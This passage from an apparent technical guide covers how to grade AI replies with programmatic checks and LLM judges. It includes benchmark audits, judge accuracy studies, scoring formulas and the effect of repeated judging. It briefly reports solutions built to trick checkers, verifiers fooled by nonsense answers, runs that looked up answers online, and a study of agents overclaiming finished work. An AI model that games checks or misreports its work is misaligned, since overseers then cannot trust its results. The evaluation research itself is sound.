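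$$s = s_R + (1-s_R)\,s_J \qquad f = f_R + (1-f_R)\,f_J$$

Both can only go up, so the combination has at least as many false passes as the rule alone.

With the MATH-500 rates from the table, the result is rather bad. Take 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the answers it receives:

1. The rule passes 717 correct answers and no wrong ones. It fails the other 83 correct answers and all 200 wrong ones.
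2. The judge receives those 283 answers. It rescues 70 of the 83 correct ones.
3. It also passes 67 of the 200 wrong ones.
4. The reported total is 717 + 70 + 67 = 854.

The true number of correct answers is 800. The rule alone would have given a total 83 too low, and the combination gives a total 54 too high. The combination's total is closer, but it counts 67 wrong answers as correct.

A better judge makes the method worthwhile. Huang and colleagues tested it on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their four mathematics datasets for the checkers:

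| Scorer | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face checker alone | 87.7% | 98.8% |
| Checker, then a general 1.5B model | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| Checker, then General-Reasoner's verifier | 97.6% | 98.0% |

The two judges are about the same size (1.5 billion parameters), but General-Reasoner's verifier was trained specifically for this job. It was also fairly easy to fool with nonsense answers, so its good results on ordinary answers don't show whether it is safe to use as a training reward.

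Combining the rule with the judge leaves three kinds of error. The rule's false passes remain, such as the off-by-one answers above. Some correct answers, probably the most unusual ones, fail both the rule and the judge. The judge also adds false passes of its own, which studies rarely report, as Gupta and Joshi note. People could catch most of these errors by reviewing three small samples: answers that passed the rule, answers that failed the rule but passed the judge, and answers that failed both.

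### Checks that language models write

Writing a good check for every task takes a lot of work, so VerifierBench tests how well language models can do it. An agent receives the same instructions and environment it would get to solve a task, but instead writes a program that should pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. The benchmark then runs that program on solutions the agent hasn't seen.

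The 222 tasks involve calling tools, changing records or fixing code, and have 4,993 test solutions in total. The valid ones are the 222 reference solutions, 840 copies with cosmetic changes and 504 solutions that take a different route. The invalid ones are 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 deliberate attempts to trick the check.

Yin and colleagues first had to test the original benchmarks' checks and threw out 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

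All 19 models wrote checks that were better at failing bad solutions than at passing good ones. Across the models, sensitivity ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and specificity from 79.2% to 96.3%. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with 67.4% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity. (Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.8% and 90.4% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.) Sensitivity was especially low, averaging 27.7%, when the check had to inspect changed records.

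The false fails behind those averages came mostly from checks that failed every solution to their task, good or bad. In the records of nine models, such checks produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of all false fails.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a separate batch of checks. In one run, 75 of its 222 checks failed every solution, which caused 551 of the 587 false fails. The other 147 worked quite well, passing 979 of the 1,015 valid solutions for their tasks (96%). Trying each check on one solution known to be correct would have exposed all 75 useless ones.

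The useless checks also inflate the average specificity, because a check that fails every answer has a specificity of 100%. Without them, the average in that run drops from 95.0% to about 92%.

Yin and colleagues read a selection of the faulty checks. One was meant to identify three office products in a shop's records, but its keyword list left out headphones, so it found only two and failed all nine valid solutions. Another rejected any patch to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task didn't forbid such patches and the reference solution included one.

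The agents had tested their checks, but in some cases only with solutions that avoided the mistaken condition. In other cases, no correct solution had passed the check before the agent submitted it. These cases were chosen deliberately, so they don't show how common each cause is. The remedy for both problems is to run the check on a known correct solution, then on several others that differ from it in ways the task allows.

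### Passing tests and acceptable code

Software tests can fail good code for the same reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed immediately.
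- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various problems.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. The reviewers found flaws in 82 problems, so if they were right, at least 16% of the full set of 500 is flawed. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%.

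Flaws like these can also reward memorisation. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` without saying so clearly. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the real project had added this parameter in a later version. A model trained on the project's history can pass such a test, while a model that programs equally well but wasn't trained on it will fail. The false-fail rate is then uneven, as in the ranking example, and favours whichever model has memorised more. OpenAI found signs that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

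False passes happen when the tests cover too little. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, lowered scores by up to 28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a deliberate search found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. False passes are probably much rarer when a model is honestly trying to fix the bug.

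But adding tests can cause new false fails. On another benchmark, MBPP, the original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger test set failed. On inspection, only about half of those programs were really wrong.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after finding faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro too. In that audit, human reviewers and an automated pipeline both classified the problems. The human reviewers chose tests that check too little as the most common issue for 9.4% of the tasks, while the pipeline did so for 4.1%. Evaluators who rely on a model to find gaps in their tests may therefore miss some.

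Whether a pass is false also depends on whether it is meant to show that a patch fixes the bug or that the project would accept it. METR's maintainers applied the second, stricter standard and would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which the maintainers accepted human patches. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points lower on average than their test scores. The maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement over those patches was apparently about finishing touches.

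METR also looked for false fails. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI looked for tests that *could* reject a correct patch, focusing on the tasks models failed most. METR checked whether particular failed patches were good, and many patches that fail a faulty test may be bad anyway. With only 27 issues in the sample, the true share of issues with a wrongly failed patch could also be as high as 19%.

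FrontierCode tries to measure directly whether a patch is acceptable. Maintainers of open-source projects write the tasks and decide which criteria are blockers. They would refuse a patch that failed a blocker, so it scores zero. In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had used the function, so the patch would have passed an ordinary test of behaviour. It failed the maintainer's criteria because, if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

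FrontierCode checks a model's own tests by running them on the original code, where they must fail. A language model can also adapt the benchmark's tests to a patch before they run, so that a good patch isn't rejected over a function name. That should prevent failures like the one with `get_annotation`, but the score then no longer comes from a purely deterministic check. Version 1.1 also gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026.

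Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe this as a reduction in false passes in one place and in all misclassifications in another. The figure also comes from the company's own analysis of its benchmark. FrontierCode still depends on an LLM judge to assess readability and coding style.

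## Giving a judge only what the checks cannot settle

LLM judges make mistakes even on questions that a program can settle, which is a reason for the shop not to have a judge score all four requirements. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentJudgeBench* by having a program and six LLM judges score the same tool calls.

### Judges on questions a program can answer

The benchmark has 3,808 invented business tasks. Each offers 8 to 19 tools, and the correct plan calls two to five of them. Every task comes in an easy, a medium and a hard wording. The harder wordings are vaguer, but the correct calls stay the same. Five language models planned the calls without running them, and the program gave each plan four scores between 0 and 1:

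- **Tools:** 1 minus the number of missing and superfluous tools, divided by the number expected (but never below 0).
- **Arguments:** whether each call has the right argument names, with half credit if it has extra ones.
- **Order:** the share of positions that hold the expected tool.
- **Coverage:** the share of expected tools that appear anywhere.

The judges scored the same four things as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the correct calls in the prompt and once without. If $p$ is the program's score and $\ell$ the judge's, their agreement is

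$$100 \times (1 - \text{average of } |p - \ell|)$$

Suppose the shop's agent reads the refund policy before the order, while the reference has those two lookups the other way round. The program gives 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, where the 0.5 is for matching only two of the four positions. A judge that gives full marks on everything then has an agreement of 87.5%.

These are the average agreements over the five planning models, in percent:

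| Judge | Easy, no reference | Easy, reference | Hard, no reference | Hard, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 78.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.6 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.4 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.6 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Full marks every time | 88.9 | 88.9 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

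The last row shows the agreement for a baseline that always returns 1. This equals the plans' average score, which is high because most plans were largely right. On hard wordings without a reference, the best judge beat the baseline by only about 4 points. On easy wordings with a reference, three of the six judges did worse than the baseline.

This is partly due to the prompt, which instructed the judges to give full marks unless they saw a clear violation. When Verma and colleagues changed the default score to 0.5, agreement on hard wordings without a reference rose by 5.6 points for the weakest planning model, but by 1 point or less for three of the five models. Newer judges would probably do better too.

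Showing the judges the correct calls helped five of the six on hard wordings and hurt four of the six on easy ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hurt the most, mainly when scoring the order of the calls. In one task, a user wanted to know how fast bacteria were growing in some cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life. The plan left out the call for shelf life, so the program scored its order 0.67. With the correct calls in the prompt, Gemini scored the order 1, apparently because the calls in the plan came in a sensible order. Without them it gave 0.5, but its stated reason was a repeated call, not the missing one.

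The paper attributes this to some judges anchoring on the reference. As a control, the researchers swapped in the correct calls for a different task, and Gemini's agreement with the program barely changed. They take this as confirmation, but the result is strange, because a judge that really compared each plan with an unrelated reference should have failed nearly everything. Perhaps the mere presence of a reference changes how Gemini scores. The control's figures also differ from the main results by up to 3 points under the same conditions, so the control is hard to interpret.

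The program also made mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with 92.7% of its scores overall on 120 hard tasks, but with only 82.5% of its argument scores. In the disputed cases, it had usually marked down an extra argument that the tool accepts but the reference plan doesn't use. GPT-5.4's own plans also scored slightly lower on hard wordings than those of the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the program penalises some good plans for differing from the reference.

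Even so, the program came much closer to the reviewers than any judge. The best judge (GPT-OSS-120B) had 79.4% agreement with the human-corrected scores, while the program would have at least 92.7%. The true gap may be smaller, because each task had only one reviewer, who saw the program's scores before deciding. But when a check has false fails like these, fixing the rule makes more sense than giving the question to a judge.

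### One overall score or separate criteria

That leaves the explanation for the judge. The shop could describe what a good explanation looks like and ask for one overall grade, or it could ask several smaller questions.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared designs like these for the research organisation RAND. They tested five methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded answers, covering persuasive essays, biology and harmful requests. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's, expressed as a share of the scale.

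The simplest method, one prompt with the whole rubric and one overall score, did best, with an error 9 to 25 percentage points below that of the baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into criteria was consistently worse than the simpler approaches. Metaprompting and automatic prompt optimisation also did poorly, often because they added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples. Giving the judge a list of items to look for may help with small models or very long rubrics, but it had no consistent advantage. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, but say their study is too limited to show that this holds in general.

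*AutoSCORE* (2025) splits the work between two model calls. The first extracts the parts of a student's answer that matter for the rubric, and the second assigns the score. On four sets of student answers, its scores agreed better with human scores than those from a single call. This seems to contradict the previous point, but the second call still assigns the final score, so the method doesn't build it from many small verdicts.

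The right choice probably depends on what the score has to match. An essay examiner gives an overall grade, and a sum of small verdicts will only reproduce it if the weights happen to match the examiner's. The shop has no such grade to reproduce, and it wants to know what to repair. It can therefore split "explain the decision clearly" into two questions:

1. Does the reply give a reason for the amount that agrees with the policy?
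2. Could a customer who has never read the policy understand that reason?

"You get half back because the kettle was damaged" fails the first question but passes the second. A single clarity grade could easily hide that failure.

### Are small criteria easy to judge?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 18 models to test the common assumption that a judge will have little trouble once the questions are small enough. Each of its 2,458 items has a model's output, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output met it. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (word pieces), and the other 843 concern records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens.

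The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The refund judge from the first section, with 95% and 75%, would score 85%, and a coin flip scores 50%. Here are some of the results:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
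| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges were about as good as the human annotators, even though the final verdicts came partly from those same annotators. But the criteria weren't easy for people either. Two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. These were also unusually good criteria, because Peng and colleagues had already removed the ones that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. A rubric written quickly would probably give worse results.

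A judge's small error rate also adds up over many criteria. The rubrics in ResearcherBench have about 14 criteria per question. If a judge is right on 90% of criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all 14 right only 23% of the time, since $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$. An average over the criteria is less affected because some errors cancel out, but if every criterion must pass, a single error can change the result.

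The judges' mistakes were mostly of two kinds. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, which produced false passes. In a simplified example from the paper, an assistant is told not to reveal a secret key and not to mention that rule. It refuses to give a user the key but mentions the rule. The criterion requires the assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, yet the judge passes the response because the refusal was right. Other times the judges added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording, which produced false fails.

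So splitting helps most when the evidence for each criterion is short and easy to find. Judges did best on the format of research reports, and worse on reasoning and facts. In the coding records, the evidence for one criterion may be spread over many tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. It is much easier to find in a refund reply of under 150 words.

Asking several questions in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. With four or five criteria per call, all six models the researchers tested did worse on the coding records, often by more than 10 points. On research reports, the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. The shop could probably ask its two questions together, though separate calls are safer. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, uses one call per criterion by default so that an impression of one quality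 doesn't affect the verdict on another.

### Wording the prompt

More detailed or stricter instructions don't reliably make a better judge. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that demanded explicit and complete fulfilment of each criterion. On the coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. They ran this on a fifth of the items, so some of the difference may be noise. In AgentJudgeBench, defining each score in the prompt improved one judge's agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a loosely worded request. With another judge and planning model, the gain was smaller, and there was a slight loss on hard wordings.

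Adding graded examples may help a little. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, and five examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 others wrong. The shop should therefore try two or three prompts on replies that people have already graded, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge.

Besides the reply, the judge needs to see the policy and the purchase details, or it can't tell whether the reason given is correct. Whether to include a reference reply is less clear, because there are many good ways to explain a refund, and the results with tool calls suggest that a reference can distort a judge's scores as well as improve them.

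### Yes or no, a scale, or a probability

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to compare with a human one and easy to act on. A scale keeps more information, since it can distinguish a slightly awkward explanation from an incomprehensible one, but someone has to define every point on it.

In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, on 100 invented chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. On four graded qualities, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. This shows that the exact step on a scale means rather little. It doesn't prove that yes-or-no questions are more reliable, because the test included only one, and matching one of two labels by luck is easier than matching one of several. The middle step accounts for much of the disagreement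 between judges. In two pairs of judges that Verma and colleagues examined closely, about 95% or more of the disagreements involved at least one score of 0.5.

The shop can also read more than the written verdict. Before a model writes "4", it assigns a probability to each possible score, and a program with access to these probabilities can compute the expected score:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_s s \cdot p(s)$$

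Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40% to the scores 3, 4 and 5 for one reply, and 40%, 50% and 10% for another. If it always picks the most likely score, it will give both replies a 4, but their expected scores are 4.3 and 3.7.

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared written scores with expected scores and found that the expected scores followed the human ranking better in most runs. They also trained a small model to combine the scores of six judges. Its average rank correlation with human scores (where 1 means the same order) was 0.263 given only the written scores and 0.310 given only the expected scores. Both correlations are low. All six judges were small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the benefit may be different for a strong judge.

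Liu and colleagues tried five scoring scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

An expected score minimizes squared error only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often people give each score. It can also hide a split. On a scale from 1 to 3, a judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 3 gets the same expected score, 2, as one that puts all of it on 2. The method also requires a provider that exposes the probabilities. For the shop, a plain yes or no to each question is enough to start with. If it can get the probabilities, it could send replies to a person when the probability of a yes is near 50%.

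### Combining the checks and the judge

The obvious way to combine the results is a weighted average. Say the shop gives the refund amount 3 points, the link 2, the length 1 and the explanation 2, with the explanation's points depending on a yes to both questions. Now compare two replies about the kettle:

| | Amount (3) | Link (2) | Length (1) | Explanation (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
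| Promises $60, otherwise good | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 62.5% |
| Promises $30, but is long and unclear | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% |

The scores are equal, but the first reply promises the customer money that the shop doesn't owe. A failed check on the amount should therefore override everything else:

$$S = g \times \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of requirement $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The factor $g$ is 0 if the reply fails any check that the shop has declared a blocker, and 1 otherwise. The first reply now scores 0 and the second still scores 62.5%. Rao and Callison-Burch's formula instead gives serious faults negative weights and sets any total below zero to zero. With that formula, a penalty of 8 points for a wrong amount would also reduce the first reply's score to 0, but a penalty of 2 would leave it at 37.5%.

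A check should be a blocker only if failing it makes a reply unacceptable, however good the rest is, and if the check rarely fails good replies. The word limit doesn't meet the first condition, because a clear and correct reply of 151 words is still useful. A crude text search for the amount doesn't meet the second condition. If it wrongly fails 15% of otherwise perfect replies, their average score drops by 15 points when the check is a blocker, but by only 5.6 points when it counts for three-eighths of the score. The shop should therefore use the separate `refund_amount` field and have its software insert that amount into the message.

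The whole procedure for one reply is then:

1. A program confirms that the reply has a readable amount field. It records a missing field separately from a wrong amount.
2. The program compares the amount and the link with the correct ones and counts the words.
3. The judge receives the customer's question, the purchase details, the policy and the message, but not the results of the checks. It answers the two questions with "yes", "no" or "cannot assess".
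4. If the amount or the link is wrong, the reply scores 0. Otherwise the shop applies the weights.

A person should look at the replies that the judge can't assess on some criterion. In their main tests, Rao and Callison-Burch left such criteria out of the score, but then a reply with a baffling explanation could get all 6 remaining points and score 100%.

The shop could save money by skipping step 3 for replies that have already failed a blocker, since their score is 0 anyway. But it would no longer know how clear its assistant's explanations are overall. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 replies have a wrong amount and 40 of those are clear, while 760 of the other 900 are clear. The true share of clear explanations is 80%, but the shop would report 84.4%. If it wants to publish a figure for clarity, it has to judge the failed replies too, or at least a random sample of them.

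## Running the same judge several times

The shop's procedure calls the judge once for each reply. A second call with the same prompt and reply may return a different verdict, which matters if the shop sends every failed reply back for rewriting. The shop can repeat the call and combine the verdicts, but this is least helpful for replies whose verdicts vary the most between calls.

### Why the verdict changes

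At temperatures above zero, a judge's verdicts vary between runs mainly because of sampling. The model draws each next word at random according to its probabilities, so its reasoning can differ from run to run and lead to a different verdict. At temperature zero the model makes no random draws, but the probabilities can still change slightly from call to call.

That change comes from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, as *The Token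 Not Taken* (2026) points out, but the customer can't control which batch a request lands in. Some models also send each word through only a few of their parts, known as experts, and according to *DiFR* (2025), the other requests in the batch can affect which experts a word goes to.

Usually these differences are too small to matter. But when two words are almost equally probable, the judge may write a different one, and everything after it can change. This may be why judges that reason before giving a verdict vary more. When Yorke reran GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the outcome changed on 17.7% to 21.2% of prompts if the judge reasoned first, but on only 2.0% to 7.0% if it returned just a label. The label-only prompt isn't clearly better, though, because it produced ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5% and left out some of the other instructions.

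Evaluators who run a judge on their own hardware can remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines wrote software whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it gave identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model but lowered throughput by about 61.5%, a loss that another team later reduced to about 34%.

### How often the verdict changes

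In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge 29 tasks with two answers each. Each judge compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. A task's flip rate is the share of its 50 comparisons that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge prefers one answer 43 times and the other 7 times, the flip rate is 14%.

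The average flip rate was 13.6%, but most tasks were far from it. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about three in ten tasks had no flips. For each judge, 8 of the 29 tasks had a flip rate above 20%, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie, so the most common of the three verdicts may get less than half of the votes. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

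These pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The typical gap between the two answers to a task was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Yet when the judges had to compare the answers, they usually picked a winner. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. It's also possible that a direct comparison reveals small differences that don't show up in the scores when both answers are near the top of the scale. The study has no human verdicts on these answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

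The 13.6% figure is probably too high for ordinary evaluations. The study used a small set of close pairs and two small, older models from one company. It also randomised the order of the answers, so some of the flips may be due to position bias. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a stronger judge on a different task was much more stable. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the records of 774 runs eight times each. In every run the agent had not covered everything it was supposed to, and the judge decided whether the agent had admitted this, omitted it or claimed otherwise. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the records, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

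Other studies report how often two runs disagree, which gives a higher number. If 14% of calls depart from the usual verdict, two calls will disagree about 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$). Yorke's 21.2% is the rate at which two runs disagree, so it isn't directly comparable with Yagubyan's 13.6%.

Changes in verdict are concentrated on close calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of one benchmark's comparisons, and on those, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly GPT-4.1 preferred one answer. Rerunning the judge changed 43.4% of outcomes where it had shown no preference and about 5% where its preference was strong.

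The judge's probabilities can also show which verdicts are unstable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the model Jev returned the probability that an answer met a criterion. Over five passes, every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A team with access to such probabilities might therefore find most of its unstable verdicts with a single call, by looking for probabilities near 0.5.

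### Averaging repeated scores

For scores on a scale, the reliability of the mean of $k$ repeats is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

$\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between the answers' long-run average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same answer. The formula assumes the repeats are independent. A result of 1 means scoring the answers again would give exactly the same averages.

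In Yagubyan's study, a single score had a reliability of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the total variance for GPT-4o-mini is 1, its item variance is 0.575 and its repeat variance is 0.425, so three repeats give $0.575/(0.575 + 0.425/3) \approx 0.80$. The same calculation for other numbers of repeats gives:

| Repeats | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
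| 3 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

These values depend on the answers as well as the judge. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, or a variance of 0.36. If the shop's replies differed much more in quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would give a single score a reliability of $4/(4 + 0.36) \approx 0.92$. The shop should therefore also look at the noise in points. Averaging $k$ repeats divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{k}$, so four repeats would reduce it from 0.6 to 0.3 points.

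An average over many answers varies much less between repeated runs than a single score does. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 answers per task ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical score difference between neighbours in the ranking.

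They also compared this noise with the disagreement between three judge models. For a single answer, the standard deviation between the judges was two to four times that between runs of the same judge. On one measure, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823 for the same answers. Running one judge repeatedly would not close that gap, so it may be better to divide the calls among several judges.

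If the shop only wants a total, it should usually spend extra calls on more questions. With $n$ questions and $k$ repeats of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}{n}$$

With GPT-4o-mini's figures, 1,000 calls give a variance of 0.001 when each scores a different reply, and 0.0033 when they score 200 replies five times each. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reached a similar conclusion about leaderboards of ten models. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts would have been too few to separate five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs, depending on the judge, even if the judge had been perfectly repeatable. The judge's own noise made at most one more pair impossible to separate.

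### Taking a majority vote

For yes-or-no verdicts, the shop can take a majority vote. Let $q$ be the chance that a single call departs from the judge's usual verdict on a reply. If the calls are independent, a majority of three departs from it when two or three of the calls do:

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

With $q = 0.14$, this is about 5%. These are the results for other values of $q$ and larger votes:

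| Flip rate of the reply | 1 call | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 14% | 14% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Three calls to the judge are plenty when its verdict on a reply rarely changes, but even eleven leave a lot of doubt when the verdicts are split almost evenly.

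This is why an average flip rate makes repeats look more useful than they are. Suppose that 700 of the shop's 1,000 replies never flip and the other 300 have a flip rate of 45%. The average is 13.5%, and single calls give 135 unusual verdicts. Taking the majority verdict of three calls still gives about 128. If every reply had a flip rate of 13.5%, majorities of three would give only about 50.

Yagubyan's data show the same effect. A single call matched the 50-trial verdict 86.6% of the time. The majority verdict of three calls matched it about 90% of the time, less than the 95% that the average flip rate would suggest. Reaching 95% took 11 repeats on average. For the 15 tasks with a flip rate of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 repeats, and 50 repeats weren't enough to reach 95%.

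The shop could save calls by running the judge three times and adding more runs only if the verdicts disagree. This would miss some borderline replies, since a reply with a flip rate of 40% gets three matching verdicts 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$).

A majority vote can also make a judge more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models decide whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and ran each model three times. These are their balanced accuracies against human labels, in percent:

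| Judge | Single run, average | Majority of 3 | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The majority was 1.2 to 2.5 points better than a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, but those losses are at most 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that switching off sampling makes the verdicts repeatable without improving them. Temperature zero is sensible for a single call. If the shop plans to take a vote, it should probably leave sampling on, because at temperature zero most of the repeats will return the same verdict.

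The gain was small because voting removes only errors that vary between calls. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a reply 60% of the time, a majority vote over eleven calls will be wrong about 75% of the time.

### Stable judges that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested this with two small judges that run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each judge scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same responses.

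| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more repeatable but less accurate judge. Its repeated scores for a response had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points, about a hundredth of its average distance from the human score, so averaging them barely helped. Disagreement between the annotators can't explain the gap between Llama's scores and the human scores, since the annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967.

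The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and half of them were at most 77 characters long. Larger judges would probably do better on more typical answers, but they can be stable and biased too. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of 0.988 but a position bias of 12.5 percentage points.

### Mean, median, majority or tie

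For scores on a scale, the mean is the usual choice because it uses every score and the formula above applies to it. The median is better if the judge occasionally returns a stray score. If five repeats give 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3.4 and the median is 4, which is probably closer to what the judge would normally give. But the scores 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 also have a mean of 3.4, and their median of 5 hides the wide split between 1s and 5s. The shop should store the individual scores so that it can find replies like this and have a person review them.

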